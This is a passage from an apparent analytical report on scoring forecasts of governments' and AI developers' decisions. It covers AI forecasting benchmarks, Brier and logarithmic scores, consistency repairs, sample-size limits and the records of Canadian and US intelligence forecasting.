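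The other main test is ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In 2025 the institute had expected parity in late 2026. But the superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in July 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments for differences between the questions. The institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

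Half of the benchmark's questions concern data series, such as share prices and counts of conflict events. The institute acknowledges that these may favour AI systems, which can look up a lot of data and calculate base rates quickly. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the institute considers them a better test of judgement about one-off events. In July Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those questions for the first time.

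Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison. According to Dominus, it argued that an AI system that keeps improving should not compete against human forecasts from two years earlier. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown.

Dominus then checked how much the forecasters on ForecastBench improved on those prices. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price supplied with the question, and none was reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. The benchmark's own models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this doesn't mean the AI systems cheated. But their scores on market questions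 are weak evidence of how well they would forecast an export ban that had no betting market.

An AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants may not have been the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a largely favourable essay by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

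None of these results covers rivals' decisions alone. Metaculus's spring tournament had a question on whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March 2026, and the Cup had one on whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. But the same contests also covered car deliveries, a virus outbreak and the price of oil. Metaculus breaks down its results by question format and the Forecasting Research Institute by question source, so neither gives a separate score for strategic decisions. Lu's breakdown by subject comes closest. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.120 on politics and governance, better than its 0.135 overall, but that category included Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's approval ratings as well as decisions such as when they would debate.

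The AI systems did slightly worse than the professionals on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions and better on its numerical ones. Whether a developer or state will make a particular decision is a yes-or-no question, so this is a reason for some caution about relying on AI forecasts, though a weak one because there were so few questions. A stronger reason is that forecasters of rivals often ask conditional questions, about what one party will do if another acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that researchers did not yet know how much the systems had improved.

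AI forecasts can still be useful alongside a market price. Alur and colleagues found that their system was slightly less accurate than the market price on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. The benefit may shrink as more AI systems trade. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes a founder of Preseen who expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon. A price that already reflects AI forecasts provides less independent information, so there is less reason to average it with another AI forecast and then extremise the result (move it closer to 0% or 100%). Asking the AI system for a forecast before showing it the price helps, even if that first answer is less accurate.

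### Consistency between related forecasts

Forecasts of related events can contradict each other. If a team gives a 30% chance of an invasion by June and a 20% chance of one by December, at least one number is wrong, because an invasion by June is also an invasion by December. Yuan and colleagues consider three rules for consistent forecasts. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and so must the probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes. If one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second.

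Traders have a financial incentive to correct such errors. If a Yes share costs 30 cents for an event happening by June and 20 cents for the same event happening by December, a trader can buy No for June and Yes for December for a total of 90 cents. At least one of the two shares will pay $1. Committees and AI systems that answer each question separately have no such incentive.

Combining forecasts can create new contradictions. Suppose three analysts consider whether a company will release a model fully, release it in stages or hold it back. Each gives a different option 60% and the other two 20% each. The median for every option is 20%, so the medians add up to only 60%, while the means add up to 100%. Metaculus scales the medians up so that they total 100%.

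Projection, the simplest repair for contradictory forecasts, replaces them with the closest consistent set. The two invasion forecasts, 20% and 30%, would both become 25%. This can never increase their total squared error, because the real outcomes are also consistent. But it can make the most important forecast less accurate. If the 20% came from careful research and the 30% from a hasty guess, projection improves the guess but makes the better forecast worse.

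Yuan and colleagues trained a language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. They tested it on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the ordering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −53% |
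| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every contradiction and made the forecasts less accurate, so consistency alone is poor evidence of quality. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the trained model, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The questions were general, and it is uncertain how much the method would help with forecasting rivals' decisions. But a team that puts the chance of an event at 30% by June and 20% by December can still compare the reasons for the two numbers before changing either.

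## Scoring forecasts of single decisions

A team that gives an export ban a 20% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if the government then imposes the ban, because one in five such events should happen. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, compare this to predicting that a shuffled deck is unlikely to have an ace on top. People who predict this have the odds right even when an ace turns up.

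A set of forecasts is more informative than a single one. Suppose a team gives each of twenty separate events a 20% chance, so about four should happen. If ten do, the team almost certainly set its probabilities too low, because ten or more would happen only 0.3% of the time if the forecasts were correct. But nobody could tell from this which of the twenty forecasts were wrong.

Some intelligence scholars object that every question is unique, so pooling them makes no sense. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the aim is to evaluate the analysts, and that uniqueness is a reason to score their forecasts. If the same question came up repeatedly, anyone could answer it from past frequencies without an analyst's judgement.

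A single outcome is still weak evidence about which of two forecasters to believe. If one analyst gave the ban a 20% chance and a colleague gave it 60%, the ban favors the colleague by a ratio of three to one. No ban would have favored the first analyst by two to one (80% against 40%). These ratios multiply over many independent questions, so the evidence gradually comes to favor the better forecaster.

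### The logarithmic score

The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 40% for an event that happens scores ln(0.40), or −0.92, and a perfect forecast scores zero. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If one gave 60% to what happened and the other gave 20%, their scores differ by ln(3), or 1.10. As with the Brier score, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

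The two scores differ most for events that a forecaster has nearly ruled out.

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

The choice of scoring rule matters for drastic acts such as invasions, which are rare. Forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% worsens the expected Brier score by the same amount as forecasting 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. On the logarithmic score, the first error is penalized almost 90 times as much as the second. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences.

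The disadvantage of the logarithmic score is that one badly wrong forecast can outweigh years of good ones. Metaculus limits the penalty by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation, which doesn't rule out using the Brier score as well.

### Scoring a release date

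For a question about when something will happen, a forecaster who is one quarter out should usually do better than one who is three quarters out. The *ranked probability score*, which Edward Epstein introduced in 1969, takes this into account. With *r* periods in order,

RPS = [(P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)² + … + (Pᵣ₋₁ − Oᵣ₋₁)²]/(r − 1)

Here Pᵢ is the forecast probability that the event happens by the end of period *i*, and Oᵢ is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better.

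Suppose a forecaster assigns a 10% probability to a developer releasing its next model in the first quarter of the year, 50% to the second quarter, 30% to the third, and 10% to the fourth or later. The developer releases it in the third quarter.

| | By end of first quarter | By end of second quarter | By end of third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
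| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.38, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.127. This is the average Brier score for three yes-or-no questions, one about each deadline. Some definitions, including the one in scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, leave out the division and would give 0.38, so readers need to check which version they are looking at.

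Suppose a second forecaster gives 50% to the first quarter and 10% to the second, but otherwise agrees with the first forecaster. Both gave the third quarter 30%, so both have a logarithmic score of −1.20. The second forecaster's ranked probability score is worse, at 0.207, because more of the probability was far from the actual date. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, has a special rule for date ranges, and its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives near misses as the reason.

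Statisticians disagree about whether a score should give credit for probability placed on outcomes close to the one that occurred. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) distinguishes scores that do this, which are *sensitive to distance*, from *local* scores, which depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome. It argues against the ranked probability score, which is sensitive to distance. Du is concerned that the continuous version of that score rates a forecast better when the outcome falls near the middle of the forecast, however unlikely the forecaster thought that outcome.

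The same can happen with quarters. Suppose a developer will probably either launch before a competitor's spring conference or wait until the end of the year, and a forecaster gives the four quarters 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%. The forecast scores 0.218 if the release comes in the second quarter, which the forecaster thought very unlikely, and 0.252, a worse score, if it comes in the first. The logarithmic scores are in the order most people would expect, with −3.00 for the second quarter and −0.80 for the first.

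Despite this oddity, the ranked probability score still rewards honest forecasts, but its raw value is a poor guide to how surprising the date was. A buyer planning a budget may care mostly about how far the forecast was from the actual date, while a competitor choosing between two launch dates may need the logarithmic score.

### Comparing forecasters with a baseline or with each other

A forecaster who answers easy questions gets good scores without much skill. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare forecasting coin flips with forecasting whether the top card of a deck is an ace. The best possible forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.25 on the coins. On the cards the average is 1/13 × 12/13, or 0.071. (They print 0.077, which is the probability of an ace.)

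Sites also use different scales. Good Judgment Open adds the squared errors for Yes and No, so a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 there instead of 0.09.

One remedy is to measure the improvement over a fixed baseline. The baseline score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* rescales the logarithmic score so that a forecast of 50% earns zero and a perfect one earns 100. If *p* is the probability given to the actual answer of a yes-or-no question, this works out as

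baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

An 80% forecast scores +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. A baseline of 50% is easy to beat on questions about rare acts. If 5% of rivals in some reference class attack, a forecaster who says 5% every time averages +71 without knowing anything about any particular rival. For strategic decisions, a forecaster's score is more informative after subtracting the score that the base rate would have received.

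Another remedy is to compare people who answered the same question. Metaculus's peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. If three people assign probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +63, +20 and −84, which add up to zero apart from rounding. The question's difficulty largely cancels out because it was the same for everyone.

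A positive peer score may only mean that the other forecasters did badly. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (2023) resolved on 13 May 2024. The crowd's last forecast gave less than a 25% chance of a release that early, and its median date was six months later. The crowd still earned a baseline score of +9.4 and a peer score of +18.6, though these scores cover the whole life of the question, and the crowd's earlier forecasts may have been better. A crowd's median forecast also tends to have a positive peer score because it beats most of the individuals in the crowd.

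Forecasters can also manipulate how they compare with others. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), describe a forecaster who makes her own predictions look better by entering bad ones from many fake accounts. They also warn that awarding prizes only to the top few places encourages entrants to distort their probabilities.

### When to take the score

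Forecasters can revise their probabilities until the event, so their score depends on which forecast the judge uses. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened on 27 February 2025 and was due to close on 29 November. OpenAI announced the model on 7 August, and the crowd's final forecast was 99.9%. A forecast that only reaches 99.9% the day before a launch scores almost perfectly if the judge uses the final number, but it gives a competitor just one day to prepare.

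Metaculus offers two alternatives to a closing score. A *spot score* uses the forecast in place at a set time, here 14 March. The ordinary score averages over the whole planned life of the question, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. The table shows baseline scores under these rules for two invented forecasters on the GPT-5 question.

| | 60% until the last day, then 99.9% | 90% throughout |
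|---|---|---|
| Spot score on 14 March | +26 | +85 |
| Score on the day before the announcement | +99.9 | +85 |
| Average over the planned 275 days | +16 | +50 |

The late forecaster has the higher closing score, although the other forecaster gave five months' warning. The averages look low because OpenAI made the announcement after 161 days, and Metaculus scores the remaining 114 days as zero. Even someone who forecast 99.9% from the start would have averaged only +58.

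Counting the time after an event as zeros keeps forecasters from gaining by exaggerating, even though it seems unfair. Suppose a question is open for two months and, at the end of each month, a rival that has not yet acted has a 20% chance of acting. The honest opening forecast is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If the judge averages Brier scores only up to the event, the opening forecast gets full weight when the rival acts at the end of the first month and half weight otherwise. The opening forecast with the best expected score is then 47%. Giving both months equal weight in advance makes 36% the best forecast again.

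Good Judgment Open averages daily scores only over days when a forecast was active and the question was open, so this problem can affect it. Sempere and Lawsen conclude that its scoring rule does not always reward honesty.

A government that needs three months to prepare should fix a scoring date three months before the deadline, not three months before the event, because the event may never happen. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest tracking timeliness separately by recording when analysts first raised a possibility. An agency could also record when the forecast first passed the level at which its clients would act.

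### How many questions are enough

To compare two forecasters, a judge takes the difference between their Brier scores on each question and averages those differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the number of independent questions needed for an average difference of *d* to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level is

n = (1.96 × s/d)²

For a difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.25, this gives 96 questions. That standard deviation is realistic. Two forecasters would produce it if they always disagreed by 25 percentage points on events that had a 50% chance of happening.

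Even with 96 questions, the test would miss a true difference of 0.05 between two forecasters about half the time, because the measured difference would fall below 0.05 by chance. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 196 questions, and 90% of the time about 263. With ten questions, the measured difference would have to be about 0.18 to be significant.

Rare acts require even larger samples. Suppose AI developers drop a safety pledge in 10% of the periods that forecasters are asked about, and one forecaster always says 10% while another always says 2%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.0064, so the formula gives a required sample of 216 questions.

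These figures assume independent questions. Ten questions about one laboratory in one autumn are not independent, because a single decision to pause training could settle the next model's release date, its price and a competitor's response. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8. However many questions a judge adds about that laboratory, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ, here two. At that rate a comparison needing 96 independent questions would require at least 48 laboratories, even if nothing linked one laboratory to another. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Asking about one release every month doesn't help much either, since one launch date settles all the answers.

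Forecasters who gamble are also more likely to win a tournament when many questions share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions that depend on an election with two equally likely winners. A forecaster who bets everything on one candidate has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so a much better chance of finishing first than an honest forecaster. If ten questions about a laboratory all depended on one release that was equally likely to happen or not, the gambler's Brier score would be either 0 or 1, while the honest forecaster's would be 0.25. Metaculus limits the problem by giving less weight to questions it considers highly correlated, but somebody has to notice the connection.

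### What is different about AI developers

Developers rename and split products, which can make it unclear whether a forecast came true. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a developer will release its next flagship product by August, and the developer releases half of the expected features in June under another name and the rest in October. The forecast's Brier score is 0.04 if the judge counts the June release as the flagship and 0.64 if the judge does not.

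Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that a judge who can't decide could record the outcome as 0.5, which gives a score of 0.09. This is fair for comparing two people on the same question, because the gap between their scores is the same as if the judge had averaged each person's scores under Yes and No. But in a table of ordinary scores, 0.09 would look like a good forecast, even though the judge doesn't know whether it was. It is safer to publish the totals under both answers and check whether the ranking changes.

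Some decisions also stay secret until after the judge has settled the question. Suppose developers halt a training run in 20% of the periods in question, but only half of the halts become public in time. The record then shows halts in 10% of periods. A forecaster who gives the true rate of 20% gets an average Brier score of 0.10, while one who says 10% gets a better score of 0.09 by matching the rate of publicly known halts. Judges can treat recent scores as provisional and review them after, say, a year.

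Good Judgment Open closes questions on the date of the event, even if the news comes later, and does not score forecasts made after that date. If it had asked when OpenAI would restart training in October 2026, forecasts made in the three weeks between the restart and the announcement would not have been scored.

Another difficulty is that people tend to write questions about whatever is in the news. Few would ask whether a company will drop a pledge until there is some sign that it might. Researchers sometimes write questions afterwards from news reports, which mostly describe things that happened. Paleka and colleagues describe one such set on which even simple classifiers reached over 80% accuracy by using shortcuts in the questions. A good score on these questions is weak evidence that a forecaster would notice a decision nobody was discussing.

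Counting only the questions that have already resolved causes a similar bias. If 100 year-long questions each have a 20% chance of a Yes and a constant hazard, about 11 will have resolved after six months, all of them Yes. On those, a calibrated forecaster who said 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, and someone who said 90% to everything has 0.01. Paleka and colleagues advise using only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the time of scoring.

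### Scenarios that their authors grade

Some forecasts of AI developers are stories instead of lists of probabilities, and their writers sometimes grade them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is an example. The writers know best what they meant, and publishing a grade is more open than ignoring the misses. But it's unclear how many predictions a story contains, and the grader's choices can change the result.

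Suppose a scenario contains ten claims and five come true, a success rate of 50%. If the grader splits one success, "the company releases a powerful coding agent", into four smaller claims about its price, speed, users and name, the rate rises to eight out of 13, or 62%. If the grader also decides that three of the misses were just background, it rises to eight out of ten, or 80%. A grader who wanted the scenario to do well might find both changes reasonable.

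Forecasters can also excuse a miss by saying that the event almost happened or will happen soon. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, accept that such excuses are sometimes right. In their example, a question about whether China and Japan will have a fatal clash resolves No, even though one reckless junior officer could still cause one. But a forecaster who could use these excuses after every miss would never be wrong, so they should not change the score.

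Few outsiders have tested the influential models of AI progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers. The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. It would help if scenario writers listed their claims with dates and probabilities at publication, and if two outsiders graded the claims separately. How often they disagreed would show how much the grades depend on interpretation.

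### Forecasts that change the decision

People who act on a published forecast can make it wrong or help make it right. Tetlock and Mellers point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that the September 11 attacks would not have occurred if an intelligence agency had held usable information about them. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, as an example of a forecast that helped bring about its own success. Chip companies began to plan around it because they feared falling behind, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

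When a forecast can influence the decision it predicts, an honest forecast may no longer get the best expected Brier score. Suppose a famous forecaster publishes the probability *q* that a developer will release a model by June. A high number makes competitors hurry, which puts pressure on the developer, so the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6*q*. The only forecast that matches the probability it creates is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 100% raises the true probability to 80%, and announcing 0% lowers it to 20%. Both have an expected score of 0.20, and lower scores are better, so the forecaster does better by pushing the developer toward one outcome and overstating how likely it is.

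A sealed forecast, which nobody reads until after the deadline, avoids this problem but can't help anyone prepare. If the people who receive a warning might act on it, a pair of conditional forecasts is more useful, although the judge can score only one of them.

### False alarms and misses

Tetlock and Mellers (2014) object that Brier scoring treats predicting too much and predicting too little as equally bad. They write that analysts whose only error was failing to predict the Third World War should not expect public acclaim.

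Suppose failing to evacuate before an attack does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary evacuation. A government should then evacuate whenever the probability of an attack is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The table compares two invented forecasters over the same 100 crises, ten of which end in an attack.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast | 98% in 4 crises, with 4 attacks | 20% in 40 crises, with 9 attacks |
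| Lower forecast | 6% in 96 crises, with 6 attacks | 1% in 60 crises, with 1 attack |
| Brier score | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Attacks without an evacuation | 6 | 1 |
| Unnecessary evacuations | 0 | 31 |
| Total cost, in unnecessary evacuations | 54 | 40 |

A and B are both reasonably well calibrated, and A has the better Brier score. But B is more useful to this government because B warned of nine of the ten attacks. If the two kinds of error were equally harmful, the government would evacuate only when the forecast probability was above 50%. A would then be more useful, because its forecasts would lead to six errors and B's to ten.

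According to scoringrules, every proper score for a yes-or-no question is a weighted sum of such costs over every threshold at which somebody might act. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. A government that knows its own threshold can calculate the cost directly, as in the table. It can use the general scores to compare forecasters whose clients have different thresholds.

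A forecaster's probability should not depend on how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) distinguish a forecaster's ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones from the choice of how readily to raise an alarm. Critics demand more warnings after a missed attack and fewer after several false alarms. An agency that moves its threshold each time trades one kind of error for the other without getting better at forecasting.

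Giving more weight to important questions can help, but the judge must choose the weights before the outcome is known. If the judge counts a forecast nine times when an attack happens and once when it doesn't, an analyst who believes the chance of an attack is 10% gets the best expected Brier score by saying 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that managers rate the priority of each question in advance. The question then has the same weight whether or not the attack happens, and the analyst does best by saying 10%.

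## How accurate forecasts of states' decisions have been

Intelligence agencies rarely score their own forecasts. One exception was the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. From 2005 to 2011, its analysts used a fixed list of phrases with assigned probabilities, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain". Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared those probabilities with what happened.

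### The Canadian forecasts

The division's reports contained 3,881 judgements. About a quarter explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional forecasts. That left 2,315 ordinary forecasts, of which 1,943 gave numerical probabilities, and 1,562 of those had a clear outcome. After some smaller exclusions, Mandel and Barnes analysed 1,514. Barnes had run the division, but two specialists from outside it judged the outcomes. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90%.

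The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, where lower is better. Giving every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened would have scored 0.240. Excluding a few forecasts of exactly 50%, 94% were on the right side of 50%. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts had put a higher probability on the first about 94% of the time. This figure was 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior ones, and 97% for easier forecasts and 91% for harder ones.

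Calibration was good, though stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. They were most underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Psychologists usually find that people are overconfident about hard questions instead. Mandel and Barnes suggest that because analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers, they hedge more when a mistake would be serious.

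Extremising the forecasts with a factor of 2.2 reduced the typical gap from 13 points to four. A simpler version, which used only the probabilities on the division's own scale, turned 75% into 90%, 90% into 100% and 10% into zero. Mandel and Barnes chose the correction and tested it on the same forecasts, so the improvement on new ones would probably be smaller. They warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts. The correction would be especially risky for forecasts of war. The division once gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The simpler version would have changed that to zero, and if either country had attacked, the forecast's logarithmic score would have been infinitely bad.

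*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. Mandel and Barnes could translate 2,013 into numbers, and for these they again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. The other 1,609, or 44%, were too vague to translate. When they counted every vague forecast as a 50% probability, the full set still did much better than various kinds of guessing.

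Policymakers may have got less out of these forecasts than the scores suggest. Mandel explains in Policy Options that the division left the numerical probabilities out of its finished reports, so readers saw only words such as "unlikely". Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that accuracy falls substantially if readers interpret these words for themselves. The score of 0.074 measures the accuracy of the probabilities the analysts meant, so a minister who took "unlikely" to mean 40% was using a worse forecast.

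### How many of the forecasts expected a change?

Mandel and Barnes report that the Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with only about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. But Tetlock and Mellers point out that the experts had often forecast five years or more ahead, whereas 59% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy. The raters who classified questions as easier or harder already knew the answers, so hindsight may have made some hard questions look easy to them.

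Easy topics are unlikely to be the main reason for the good scores. In the 2017 study, the forecasts that the analysts had highlighted as key judgements were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts with probabilities of at most 5% or at least 95%, presumably the easiest, were worse than the others at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

But a topic can be difficult and important and still end with nothing changing. Neither study reports how many forecasts concerned a deliberate move by a government, or how many expected no change. The two examples that Mandel and Barnes quote both expected things to stay as they were. One is the forecast about an offensive war. The other gave a 90% chance that distrust between a country and an armed group would keep them from forming a stronger alliance. (The published version leaves out the names, and "armed" may be wrong, since it says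 only "Group Y".)

The overall scores aren't enough to settle this, because an analyst can word a forecast of no change in two ways. Suppose 100 rivals each face a decision and six of them act. An analyst who always expects inaction gives a 10% chance that "the rival will act" for half of the rivals, and a 90% chance that "the rival will hold back" for the other half. Each half includes three of the six rivals that act.

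| | Canadian analysts | Invented analyst who never expects action |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on the right side of 50% | 94% | 94% |
| Discrimination | 94% | 94% |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.058 |
| Score from giving every event the same probability | 0.240 | 0.250 |

The invented analyst does at least as well as the real ones but gives no useful warning of any of the six acts. The Canadian analysts may have foreseen many real changes, but their averages don't show whether they did. To find out, someone would have to label each forecast by whether it predicted a change and whether the outcome depended on a government's choice.

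### An American prediction market against written reports

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Analysts traded for points instead of money. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts before the market's funding ran out in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

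Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared the market with 41 highly regarded intelligence reports. They turned statements in the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. The reports expressed probabilities in words rather than numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. The analysts also gave their own forecasts before and after reading.

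The market's probabilities were on average 0.302 away from the outcome (counted as 1 or 0) and the reports' were 0.416 away, a difference of 0.114. Newer information seems to explain little of this difference, although the market's questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports were published. Newer information would have given the market a larger lead after longer delays, but its lead was 0.170 for the shortest delays and only 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days. When readers took recent events into account, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394.

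Mandel (2019) objects in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* that the readers may have reported their own opinions instead of what the reports implied. The readers' own probabilities had a correlation of 0.52 with those they attributed to the reports, and readers who forecast well also drew more accurate probabilities from the reports. By Mandel's Brier scores, the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

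| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Reports, as readers interpreted them | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary*, reply that some correlation between readers' own forecasts and the probabilities they infer from reports is inevitable, because both are about the same events. The average correlation was 0.43 when the forecast and the inferred probability came from the same reader, and 0.26 when they came from different readers. From this difference, Lehner and Stastny estimate that personal opinion explains about 12% of the variation. They also argue that a report should be judged by what its readers understand, whatever its writers meant.

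That is a good answer to the claim that the readers merely repeated their own views. It doesn't explain why individual analysts matched the market, and because they did, it is doubtful that the crowd was why the market beat the reports. The clearest problem was the reports' wording. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readers' interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

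The reports still contained useful analysis. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecasts away from the probability they thought the report implied, and 32 of those forecasts became more accurate. Apparently, readers sometimes learned enough from a report's explanation to reject its conclusion.

Neither the market nor the reports did well against a very simple baseline. The calibration figures imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who gave every event a 0% chance would have been 0.18 away from the outcome on average, compared with the market's 0.302. A constant 20% would have had a Brier score of about 0.149, better than the market's 0.188. (The comparison of Brier scores is rough, because Mandel's averages count a question once for each reader.)

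However, a forecaster who always says No never warns of anything. The market gave more than 60% to 21 events, of which 10 happened. The reports gave more than 60% to 29 events, of which 11 happened. At that threshold, the reports would have correctly warned of one more event than the market, but with 18 false alarms instead of 11. A government that cares much more about misses than false alarms might reasonably have preferred the reports.

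Stastny and Lehner don't separate governments' decisions from other events either. Their example question is whether two armed groups will have a clash that kills at least 100 people, which could happen without anyone planning it.

### The IARPA tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments. Five research teams competed to make the most accurate forecasts on hundreds of geopolitical questions. Thousands of people made over a million forecasts, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, and most questions resolved within 12 months.

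The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project trained volunteers to use base rates and watch for biases, put some of them in teams, and gave extra weight to the forecasts of those with the best records. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

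According to a well-known claim, the project's superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. The claim appears to come from a comparison by Goldstein and colleagues of the project's forecasts with those of the classified prediction market. The project's Brier score was 0.15, about 35% lower than the market's 0.23. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, tim oliver points out that the comparison covered 139 questions and that the project's forecasts came from a much larger group than the superforecasters. The analysts were also trading on a market rather than writing their usual reports. The result is good evidence for the project's way of collecting and combining forecasts, but it doesn't show how volunteers compare with analysts doing their normal work.

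The scores also need converting before they can be compared with the Canadian ones. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes the tournament's Brier score as a sum of squared errors, the doubled scale that Good Judgment Open also uses. If Goldstein and colleagues used that scale, the project's 0.15 becomes 0.075, almost the same as the Canadian analysts' 0.074. Tetlock and Mellers likewise say that their best teams scored about as well as the Canadians. On that scale, the market's 0.23 becomes 0.115, far better than the 0.188 it earned on Stastny and Lehner's questions. The market's two scores could differ this much because the questions and forecast dates were different. For the same reason, the near tie between the project and the Canadian analysts doesn't mean that the two groups were equally skilled.

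There is better evidence that some people have lasting skill at forecasting. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* examines more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years, and finds that differences in accuracy between individuals were surprisingly consistent. If luck had produced the best scores, the top forecasters should have fallen back towards the average on later questions.

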